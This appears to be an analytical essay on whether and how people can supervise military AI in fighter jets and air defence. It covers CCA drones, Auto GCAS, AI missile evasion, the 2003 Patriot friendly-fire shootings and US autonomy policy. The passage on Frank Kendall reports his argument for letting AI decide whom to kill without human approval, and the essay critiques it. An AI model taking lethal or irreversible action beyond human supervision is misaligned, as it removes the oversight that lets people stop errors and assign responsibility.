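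Nilsson said that the main work began in April, eight weeks before the first flight. The engineering was fast partly because of the aircraft's design. Donald (2025) writes in *Sweden Demonstrates Artificial Intelligence in Gripen E Air Combat Trials* that the Gripen E keeps mission software separate from flight-critical software, so engineers can update the mission software without repeating expensive clearance tests.

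Saab has since developed its own agents. In November 2026 it announced that one had controlled a Gripen E in scenarios beyond visual range, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that the company expects operational testing or use within months. Saab says the agents could support a pilot in the cockpit or fly an uncrewed aircraft alongside a crewed one.

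### How an order reaches a wingman

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) needs a longer chain of equipment because the pilot and the AI are in different aircraft. A demonstration at Edwards Air Force Base in California used the whole chain. The pilot sat in an F-35 on the ground, and the drone was an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet that General Atomics uses as a stand-in for a CCA.

According to Airforce Technology, the pilot entered commands on a tablet running Autonodyne's Bashi software. A datalink carried them to the MQ-20, where General Atomics' autonomy software matched them to "skills", the actions it can perform on request. AviationPros' *GA-ASI and USAF Conduct Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming Demonstration with MQ-20 Avenger* adds that the link ran through satellites in low orbit, so the two aircraft did not need a clear line of sight. The drone carried out tactical manoeuvres, adjusted its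 waypoints and sent the F-35 the tracks of other aircraft, based on the positions that those aircraft broadcast.

The flight lasted three and a half hours and was a sensible test of whether the parts worked together. It provides little evidence about workload, because the pilot was in a parked jet and did not have to fly it.

The tablet and the drone came from different companies but could work together because both followed the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. The US government owns this set of standards, which lets the Air Force move autonomy software between aircraft types without depending on a single supplier. In February 2026 the Air Force said it had used the architecture to put autonomy software into both of its CCA prototypes, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026).

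Pilots have given orders in flight as well:

| Date | The pilot's aircraft | The drone | What the pilot ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | F-22 | MQ-20 | A specific mission profile, through a tablet |
| February 2026 | F-22 | MQ-20 | Combat air patrols, simulated engagements and new waypoints |
| October 2026 | F-22 | YFQ-44A, a CCA prototype | High-level directives, which the Air Force did not detail |

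Lockheed Martin (2025), which led the first of these tests, called the cockpit interface simple and intuitive. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* describes the pilot as on the loop. But in SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*, a General Atomics vice president admits that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is really hard. SlashGear presents the February test as a move from the tablet to government autonomy software and the Bashi interface. Since Bashi ran on a tablet in the F-35, the software may have changed more than the device the pilot had to use.

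The October 2026 flight was the first of the three to use an aircraft that the Air Force is buying. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the F-22's pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback" while the drone's software interpreted the orders and carried them out in real time. The pilot directed only one drone. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

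### How many drones for one pilot

The Air Force ordered its first two CCA designs into production in June 2026. They are General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A, whose prototypes were called the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. The service expects to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and wants 500 by 2032 and eventually about 1,000. For fiscal 2027, it has asked Congress for $996.5 million to buy them, plus $150 million in advance funding for 2028.

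The Air Force hasn't yet chosen a primary supplier for the main software but plans to name one by summer 2027. Six companies can compete for the work over six years, and three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, started in the first round. A shared architecture can give the order "patrol" the same meaning in every program, but two programs may still fly the patrol differently. If they do, a pilot who has learned how one program flies would have to learn how the new one flies after a change of supplier.

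The Air Force also hasn't settled how many drones one pilot will direct. New Atlas reports that it plans to pair 1,000 CCAs with 500 crewed fighters, or two per fighter, but that is a purchasing plan and doesn't establish how many aircraft a pilot can manage in a fight. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, gives proposals that range from three to eight. The lower figure appears to come from Kendall, after he left office, and the higher one from Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 and would benefit if buyers saw the jet as a good controller of drones. So far the F-22 has directed a single CCA.

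### Whether delegation reduces the work

Critics of this view object that delegation replaces the work of flying with other work. The pilot has to compose orders, check that the AI interpreted them correctly and watch it carry them out. In DARPA's plan, the AI flies the pilot's own jet, which frees some attention for the battle. An F-22 pilot directing a CCA drone may get no such relief, because they still have to fly the F-22 while giving the drone orders.

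The share of a pilot's time spent giving orders to drones is roughly the number of drones, multiplied by the seconds each order takes, divided by the seconds between orders to the same drone. Suppose an order takes ten seconds to choose, enter and check, and each drone needs a new one every two minutes. Two drones then take up a sixth of the pilot's time, and three take up a quarter. Eight take up two thirds, which leaves a third for everything else, including flying the aircraft and watching the radar.

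Defenders of this view reply that the pilot can give broader orders. If the pilot tells each drone to guard an area instead of flying to a point, each may need a new order only every ten minutes. Eight drones would then take up about 13 percent of the pilot's time. The pilot could also give one order to a group of four drones and let them decide which one goes where. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in Air Force acquisition who has warned that pilots could be overwhelmed by data, takes a similar view. He said in December 2026 that in a large, fast-moving fight, the pilot should face "a relatively simple set of decisions".

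This is a good reply about average workload, but in a fight the pilot's work comes in bursts. When a group of enemy aircraft appears, every drone's play may need changing in the same half-minute. Eight orders at ten seconds each take eighty seconds, and in that time two fighters flying head-on at 500 miles an hour each close about 22 miles.

Coarser orders also leave more of the judgement to the drone. A drone on a two-minute flight to a point decides how to turn, while one guarding an area for ten minutes decides what counts as a threat, how far to chase it and when to give up. These are the minute-scale choices that, on this view, the pilot should make. Pilots can keep some of them by setting tighter limits, and they can set most limits on the ground, where they have hours instead of seconds. But planners can't foresee every fight, and a pilot who has to change the limits in the air must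 first work out what the drones have been doing for the past ten minutes.

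## The view that the machine should act alone when seconds are too short

Some emergencies leave no time to give or change an order. A pilot who blacks out in a hard turn may be seconds from the ground and cannot delegate anything. In such cases, the third camp would let the machine take control without the pilot's approval.

Some supporters of this view think the machine should take over briefly in an emergency and then give the aircraft back. Others think it should take over a task permanently once it does that task better than a person. The case for brief takeovers rests on a system that has flown in US fighters since 2014. In July 2026, Frank Kendall, the former Secretary of the Air Force, argued for permanent handover, including the choice of whom to kill.

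### How Auto GCAS keeps a jet off the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. It is designed to prevent crashes in which the aircraft is working but the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or too focused on a target to notice the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page from one of the system's developers, cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

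A Pentagon safety council found in 2005–06 that the rate of these crashes hadn't changed, although the services had added numerous ground warning systems. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) explains why the warnings didn't prevent them. Pilots switched off systems that gave too many needless warnings. An unconscious pilot couldn't respond to a warning, and a conscious one might misread it or fly the wrong escape maneuver.

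Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's navigation system to locate it on a digital terrain map. It then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a hard recovery and compares that path with the ground nearby. The system does not intervene as long as the recovery would clear the ground comfortably. When the margin is almost gone, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, making pilots feel five times their normal weight.

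Engineers found it difficult to decide how long the automatic system should wait before taking over. In flight tests in 1997, pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety so that the engineers could tell whether the pilots had pulled up sooner or later than intended. Pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it was forceful and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still work. An aircraft flying at 500 miles an hour covers about 1,100 feet in that time. By then, a pilot who had noticed the ground would normally have pulled up.

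Earlier designers had measured the margin as a height above the ground, which doesn't work well for a fighter. At 1,100 feet, a pilot descending at 1,000 feet a minute has over a minute left. A pilot diving vertically at 500 miles an hour has a second and a half, which is far too little time to pull out.

The 1.5 seconds also limited how inaccurate the system could be. The map, the sensors and the prediction of the recovery all contain errors, so the system has to start the recovery slightly early to be safe. If the errors had required a two-second margin, pilots would have found the recoveries a nuisance. The engineers therefore had to make the map and the predictions accurate enough to keep the margin within what pilots would tolerate.

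The designers of Auto GCAS decided that the system must first do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, then not impede the mission, and only then avoid a collision. Putting the system's purpose last makes sense because pilots can switch it off. Suppose a system prevents every crash while it is on, but is so annoying that pilots switch it off on one flight in ten. If crashes are equally likely on every flight, it will prevent 90 percent of them, fewer than a system that prevents 98 percent and stays on.

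Niedober and colleagues asked test pilots and engineers for the highest level on Sheridan and Verplank's automation scale that they would be comfortable with in Auto GCAS. Sixty-five percent of the pilots and 80 percent of the engineers chose level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. Level six would give the pilot a chance to veto the recovery first, which makes little sense when the margin is only 1.5 seconds. A conscious pilot can still override the recovery.

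### Aircraft and pilots saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Both pilot counts already exceed the 10 people in a forecast that DefenceTalk reported before the system entered service, which also predicted 14 aircraft saved over the remaining life of the F-16.

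One early save came during a strafing attack, a dive in which the pilot fires a gun at a target on the ground. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Auto GCAS pulled the jet out a split second before it would have crashed. In another case, a student flying with an Arizona Air National Guard squadron lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the wings level and began to climb, and the student regained consciousness and pulled up harder.

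The Air Force Research Laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths of this kind. This appears to be a design figure rather than a measured one, because *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes a system designed to prevent up to 98 percent of past accidents. Auto GCAS also needs electrical power. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that an F-16 in South Korea had a partial power failure 11 seconds after take-off and soon lost several systems, including its inertial navigation and Auto GCAS.

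### Why pilots came to accept it

Engineers began work on Auto GCAS in 1984, thirty years before it entered service. The delay was partly due to a lack of money. The Air Force had run out of resources for the work by 1996, and the system had no development programme of its own until 1998. Opposition from pilots also delayed it. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), an ASASI presentation on air safety, describes "fierce resistance" despite the lives the system might save.

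Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about why they had come to trust the system. The main reason was that it rarely intervened when it wasn't needed. The pilots had also seen it work in tests, and it recovered the aircraft the way they had been trained to. They could also tell when a recovery was coming, because two arrow-shaped marks on the display in front of the pilot move toward each other as the aircraft nears the point where the recovery begins.

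These test pilots knew the system far better than most of the people who would have to fly with it. From 2015 to 2018, the Air Force Research Laboratory therefore studied pilots in ordinary F-16 squadrons. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises the results:

| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust, in Lyons's words | Had experienced an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
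| First | 142 | 168 | "moderate at best" | About 10% |
| Second | 100 | 131 | "moderate to high" | About 20% |
| Third | 77 | 103 | "very high and universal" | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and some units flew with it off. Early faults made them unsure of it, but Ho, Sadler and colleagues found in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) that pilots who blamed such faults on hardware could still trust the system as a whole. Then stories spread of the system saving pilots. Lyons identifies the cockpit video of a student's rescue as the tipping point. Pilots also practised with a related function that lets them trigger an automatic recovery themselves, so they knew what a recovery felt like before they needed one.

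Even in the third year, about two thirds of the pilots had never experienced an activation in flight, so their trust must have come largely from training and other people's experiences. That can be reasonable, since the system really had saved pilots, but pilots can't learn from a video of a rescue how often the system acts needlessly. In the second year, pilots had become more concerned about a new kind of nuisance activation, and engineers were preparing a fix by the third. The number of survey responses also fell by nearly half over the three years, so part of the rise in trust may reflect a change in who answered.

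Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground, and Ho and colleagues found signs that the chevrons could change how pilots flew. By the third year, squadrons had incorporated them into strafing training and operations. This could make strafing safer by showing pilots how much margin they have left, or it could encourage them to use it up. Designers may well be wrong to assume that an automatic rescue system won't change how pilots fly.

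### Have Remy, an AI that evades missiles

In a 2025 project called Have Remy, the US Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin tried automatic evasion of surface-to-air missiles. Avoiding a missile is harder than avoiding the ground, because the missile follows the aircraft and there are many ways to dodge it.

The engineers trained dozens of AI agents in simplified simulations whose conditions varied at random. They expected an agent that could cope with many slightly wrong versions of the physics to cope with the real physics too. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that the training covered billions of simulated missions in hours. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, where students from the school sat in the cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air.

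At least five agents flew the X-62A that autumn, in about half a dozen flights with more than 100 test points. Participants told Aerospace America that a crew of two took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent took control and responded to a simulated missile. The crew took the controls back once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit by it or exceeded the safety limits.

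Most of the manoeuvres were familiar, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving, but some weren't. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer, recalled an agent that, to turn left, banked right and pushed the nose away, which left the crew floating out of their seats. He called the flight "extremely nauseating". An unfamiliar manoeuvre may be the best one available, but familiarity was one of the things that helped test pilots to trust Auto GCAS.

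The participants wanted to know whether skills learned in simulation would carry over to a real aircraft, and all agreed that they did. They stressed that they weren't measuring how many missiles the agents avoided, and in some scenarios escape was impossible. Lockheed Martin also tested software that monitors whether an agent in flight behaves as it did in simulation. This could eventually help with certification, since an agent that starts to fly differently from its tested version should probably not keep control of the aircraft.

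In Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026), OJ Sanchez, who runs Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division, said that after the missile warning "the pilot didn't have to do anything". But the crew had chosen the scenario and switched on the agent beforehand. Auto GCAS automatically interrupts a pilot who is busy with something else, and none of the participants' descriptions of Have Remy includes such an interruption. The flights are evidence that an AI can fly an evasion, but they don't show whether it can determine when to start one.

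### Kendall's case for giving the machine the task

In a talk on 16 July 2026 at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, a think tank, Kendall said that when AI does "a better job of deciding who to kill than the person", people should let AI make that decision, Military Times reports. He had recently published a book on the subject, *Lethal Autonomy*, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Autonomy and AI Assessment with Honorable Frank Kendall* (2026).

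He attached a condition, "you got to be confident of that". The Air Force would have to test that the AI does what its designers intended and follows specific rules, and train people to use it properly, with plenty of practice. Kendall also wanted intensive simulation to record how operators used the AI and whether their interventions had been necessary. The machine should start out better than a person at their best, not just a tired one.

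His reasons were that people get frightened and tired, while an AI doesn't, and that armed people sometimes make bad decisions because of their emotions. He said many Americans would rather have a robot than a police officer stop them in traffic, because programmers could tell the robot never to shoot, or to shoot only if a certain event occurred. He also thought an AI could easily be perfect at a rifleman's task of deciding which pop-up targets to shoot on a firing range.

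Kendall also drew on his own ride in the AI-flown F-16 in 2024. The AI took over at the touch of a button and fought a jet flown by an experienced pilot. Both aircraft lost height as they turned hard, and neither could go below 10,000 feet. At that floor, Kendall said, the AI would "pop the airplane back up" and return to the manoeuvre. He concluded that it was already as good as the best pilots "at this at least", and would beat one who was tired or inexperienced.

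The qualification "at this at least" is important. The AI could read its height from an instrument and compare it with 10,000 feet. It did not have to work out whether the other aircraft was hostile, because everyone involved had agreed on that before take-off. Even a long run of wins in such fights would be evidence of how well the AI flies, but little evidence of how well it chooses targets.

### From avoiding the ground to choosing a target

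Auto GCAS is meant to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, a goal almost no pilot would dispute, whatever the mission. The goal is less simple for an AI that evades missiles, because the turn that saves the jet could take it towards a second missile or leave a tanker undefended. A pilot choosing whom to attack has to weigh the mission, the danger to other people and what the commander would accept, and reasonable pilots may weigh them differently.

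Engineers can also check whether the system was right to act, because the terrain is mapped and recorded flight data can show whether the aircraft would have hit it. Even then, the answer isn't always clear. The Air Force Safety Center credits the F-22's version of the system with three saves between 2016 and 2021, whereas Lockheed Martin counts only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. If experts can disagree about whether a jet would have hit the ground, they will disagree far more often about whether an unknown pilot was about to attack. Acting in error can also kill people, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX, where software pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

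It also matters that Auto GCAS flies for only a few seconds. A needless recovery usually just annoys the pilot and loses some height advantage. The pilot does all the rest of the flying and so keeps the skills that Bainbridge expected automation to erode. Neither protection applies if the machine takes over a task permanently, because the pilot loses practice and returning the controls a few seconds later cannot call back a missile fired at the wrong aircraft.

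Kendall could reply that his condition already covers this, since nobody should hand over a decision before they are confident in the machine. But that confidence is hard to establish. To be 95 percent sure that an AI picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 decisions, an air force would have to see it get about 3,000 independent test decisions right in a row, because an AI that errs exactly once in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of doing that by luck. A simulator can run 3,000 tests in an afternoon, but the result applies to war only if the test cases resemble the real ones and the testers know the right answer to each. The rifle range meets both requirements, because somebody has decided in advance which targets are hostile. In a real battle, an enemy who has studied the AI will try to create situations that the tests didn't cover and in which hostile targets are hard to identify.

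### How far testing can extend automatic action

Supporters of automatic action answer that testing can add to the list of things a machine may do alone, and the history of Auto GCAS supports them. The first version used a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, and worked in only part of the F-16's range of flight. A digital map replaced the altimeter for judging how close the terrain was, and by 1998 the system covered the full range. It moved to the F-35 in 2019. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that the developers have also built a version that avoids other aircraft and combined the two into one system. Unlike terrain, another aircraft can turn unexpectedly, but the goal is still clear and the action still brief.

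Missile evasion could be the next task for the machine to do alone. It lasts seconds, a warning starts it, and the pilot nearly always wants to survive. Engineers would need to measure how often the AI evades missiles that pose no threat, and then test it with pilots who are busy with a mission and don't know when the warning will come.

Designers could not copy the timing of Auto GCAS for missile defense. Auto GCAS can wait until the last second, as long as the recovery still clears the ground. Against a missile, an early turn is often better because it forces the missile to use up energy while following. If a missile averages 2,000 miles an hour and is launched from ten miles away, the pilot has roughly 18 seconds. An AI that acts at once will sometimes interrupt a pilot who was about to respond, or abandon an attack because of a missile meant for someone else, but waiting until the pilot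 has plainly failed to respond may leave fewer ways to escape. Designers would have to choose between these errors, and pilots might accept more needless evasions in war than in training.

Choosing targets is different because more testing can't settle which choice is right when people disagree, or who answers for a wrong one. While he was Secretary, Kendall himself asked who should be responsible for an AI's performance, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. David Deptula, the retired general who is dean of the institute where Kendall spoke in July, draws the line between AI that supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and AI that controls it, Task & Purpose reports. Kendall would allow AI control once the machine had proved to be better. Those who want people to keep control of such decisions, including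 through rules on weapons, have to explain how a person can supervise a machine that decides faster than they can think.

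## The view that speed should be limited to what people can supervise

The fourth camp answers that nobody can supervise a machine that acts faster than people can follow, so designers should slow it down. Its members want to limit how fast the machine changes its plans, picks targets and fires. They can accept software that moves the control surfaces fifty times a second, because a pilot can check the results.

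On this view, a supervisor has to be able to tell when the machine is wrong and still have time to stop it. If an AI produces a new plan every second and the pilot needs ten seconds to read one, the pilot can check only one plan in ten. Stating in the air force's manuals that the pilot is in charge changes only who answers for the result. An honest designer can either slow the machine until the pilot can follow it, or admit that it acts alone and make someone else responsible for what it does.

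### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator similarly absorbs the blame, despite having had little control over the system. This protects the machine's reputation at the operator's expense. It is unfair, and it leaves the real fault in place for the next crew.

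Such an operator lacks what is often called "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons and has no agreed definition. Broadly, it means that whoever authorises an attack understands what the weapon will do, knows enough about the target to judge whether the attack is lawful, and has time to refuse. Chierici (2025), in *Intent at Hypersonic Velocity*, adds that the operator must not end up passively confirming the machine's outputs.

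A vague standard of human control may achieve very little. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years' experience with Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. He writes that for about two decades such systems had to remain under "positive human control", a term nobody clearly defined. In practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

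### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot uses radar and computers to track missiles and aircraft, and launchers to shoot them down. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that label were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado met them when it began its descent. Its transponder should have answered a coded radio query and identified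 it as friendly, but had a fault that the airmen didn't know about.

The Patriot crew thought a missile was coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider air picture. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

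The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. This is good evidence for limiting speed to what people can supervise, since a slower decision would probably have saved two lives. But if the original classification had been right, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew.

Commanders then tried to slow the system down. According to Hawley, they kept the launchers on standby so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. Then radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no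 ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered a reprimand unwarranted because the crews in both shootings had done what the Army trained them to do. The recommendation fits Elish's argument well, but the outcome of the Tornado case doesn't. US Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

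The two shootings made up nearly a fifth of Patriot's 11 engagements, though the system may have misidentified friendly aircraft only rarely. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. If Patriot had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, about four of its 13 alarms, or nearly a third, would have been for friendly aircraft. The board judged the missile defence a substantial success but recommended more operator oversight and control.

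More oversight would also have required different skills. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that found Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years. They had lost some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the air, much as Bainbridge would have expected.

### How the Navy used a similar system

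The US Navy's Aegis system can also find, select and fire at targets without an order for each shot, while a person watches and can stop it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services used these similar systems.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine favoured decisions by people |
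| Identifying a radar track | Crews learned to trust the system's label | Several qualified sailors took part, and could do the work by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Critics said it relied on "rote drills" | A 1991 manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty |

The Navy's warning described the same fault that contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. But the same manual required sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they got no correct reply. Under that rule, a Navy crew with one minute to decide might have fired too.

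Aegis was also involved in a much deadlier mistake in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. This is awkward for the fourth camp because people had the authority it wants them to have, and they misread correct information. Giving people more time probably helps, but it doesn't guarantee they will use it well.

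Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that errors are caught. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong label. They attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it.

### Supervision at hypersonic speed

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Crews facing hypersonic weapons may have less. A missile travelling a mile every second would arrive in a minute if radar first detected it sixty miles away.

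Chierici argues that such speeds put pressure on armed forces to let algorithms detect the threat, track it and decide whether to shoot. Forces would then have to verify the target and weigh the harm to civilians, as they usually do before an attack, in seconds or not at all. He also worries that attacks become harder to trace to anyone's decision, because an algorithm has no reasons for selecting a target, as a commander does for ordering a strike. The law may still hold the commander responsible for an outcome they never intended.

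His paper is valuable for its argument, but it offers no experiment and wrongly counts Anduril's YFQ-44A, a subsonic drone, among hypersonic vehicles. Chierici concedes that a machine may be less likely to confuse a hypersonic missile with an airliner, because they look very different, and that intercepting the missile at high altitude rarely harms bystanders, although debris can. He therefore wants a person to confirm what a target is except in "extreme point-defence scenarios", the last-moment defence of a particular place.

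So supervision may add least in the case that leaves the least time for it. Speed is a bigger problem when a fast weapon attacks a target that is hard to identify. In that case, the person launching the weapon can often check the target beforehand, while a defender has to react to whatever arrives.

### What the US directive requires

The Pentagon's main policy on these questions is Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

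The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding when and where to switch the weapon on, so the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show them the system's status and give them clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. By that standard, Patriot's launchers in 2003 had a poor interface, because an officer could start an engagement with an order he thought would only prepare for one.

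Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. In a letter to the Defense Secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) describes two further safeguards: the weapons operate within a limited area, and people can end their use.

These rules may soon change. A presidential memorandum ordered an update on 5 June 2026, due by early September according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 version still appears to be in force. Senator Gallego fears that a hasty revision could shorten testing or limit human judgement. He also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire (Senator Gallego's office, 2026).

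Written policy also has limited effect if project teams don't follow it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The survey covered a separate set of guidelines, the 2021 "Responsible AI" tenets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage, so a few of these gaps may close.

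### Limits that a pilot can set before the fight

The directive's limits on area suggest a practical way to supervise an AI without making it fly slowly. The pilot could make the important decision in advance, at a human pace, by setting limits on what the AI may do. For example, the pilot could authorise it to manoeuvre for two minutes, inside a box twenty miles wide and above 10,000 feet, with its weapons locked. Within those limits, the AI could turn as quickly as the aircraft allows.

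When the authority expires, the AI needs a safe action to fall back on, such as flying level or leaving the fight. But turning away from an opponent may be the most dangerous thing it could do at that moment. Designers might let it keep defending the aircraft but forbid it to start another attack.

Another remedy is to make the slower mode the default, so that someone has to choose the faster one deliberately. This can still fail, as it did with the standby launchers in Iraq. The officer who ended the slow mode didn't realise he was doing so, because the system's behaviour depended on two settings and he was thinking about only one. A better control would display the consequence, such as "the next missile track will be fired on", and ask for confirmation.

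A slow default set only by policy is also easy to abandon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy restrict them to semi-autonomous use. A commander under attack could lift that restriction with one order.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in its report *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It wants the military to certify the design before awarding a contract. The comparison of Patriot with Aegis suggests that the argument goes slightly too far, since training and doctrine made a large difference to how people used similar machines. Still, training can't supply controls that the engineers left out. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic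 mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence what it did.

Finally, designers can require separate approval for actions that can't be undone. Chierici would let an AI adjust its own trajectory but leave the final release of a weapon to a person. The Gripen E trials divided the work similarly. However, the Tornado case shows that approval does little good if the person has only the machine's information. The Patriot crew needed a second source, such as a voice link to headquarters or a map of the routes that friendly aircraft were using. The person approving an action should therefore have information that could change the decision, and enough time to use it.

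### The pilot as a handler

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes another way to supervise a machine whose reasoning people can't inspect, which is to treat it at first somewhat like a working dog, with a "handler" rather than a user. Handlers don't know exactly what a dog is thinking, but they can learn what it does well, what distracts it and when to keep it on the leash.

Wood argues that this makes responsibility easier to trace. A handler who releases a dog into a crowd is responsible for doing so, even though the dog chose whom to bite. Similarly, a pilot would be responsible for releasing an AI in conditions it was known to handle badly. This could avoid Elish's crumple zone if the pilot had a real choice and knew the risks. If a commander ordered the release, or the manufacturer hid a weakness, treating the pilot as a handler would still misplace the blame.

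The proposal also requires a more exact idea of trust. Wood distinguishes trust that a system is capable and reliable (trust in performance) from trust that it is sincere and ethical (moral trust). An AI that sometimes refuses to strike may be less reliable at hitting targets but better at sparing civilians, so a handler would have to know which kind of trust the mission requires.

Wood acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect and treats it as a starting point. For a fighter aircraft, one of the biggest differences may be that software can change within a day, as the X-62A's sometimes did, while a dog stays the same animal. A pilot who has spent a year learning how an AI behaves may have to start again after an update, so pilots would need to practice with each new version before taking it into a fight.

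### What a speed limit would cost

The obvious reply is that opponents won't slow down. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, he said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that by December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for firming up the command. Kendall's warning that a person who intervenes in a dogfight will lose supports the same argument.

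Slowing down caused problems for the Patriot units. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for seeking authorisation to be practical, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop.

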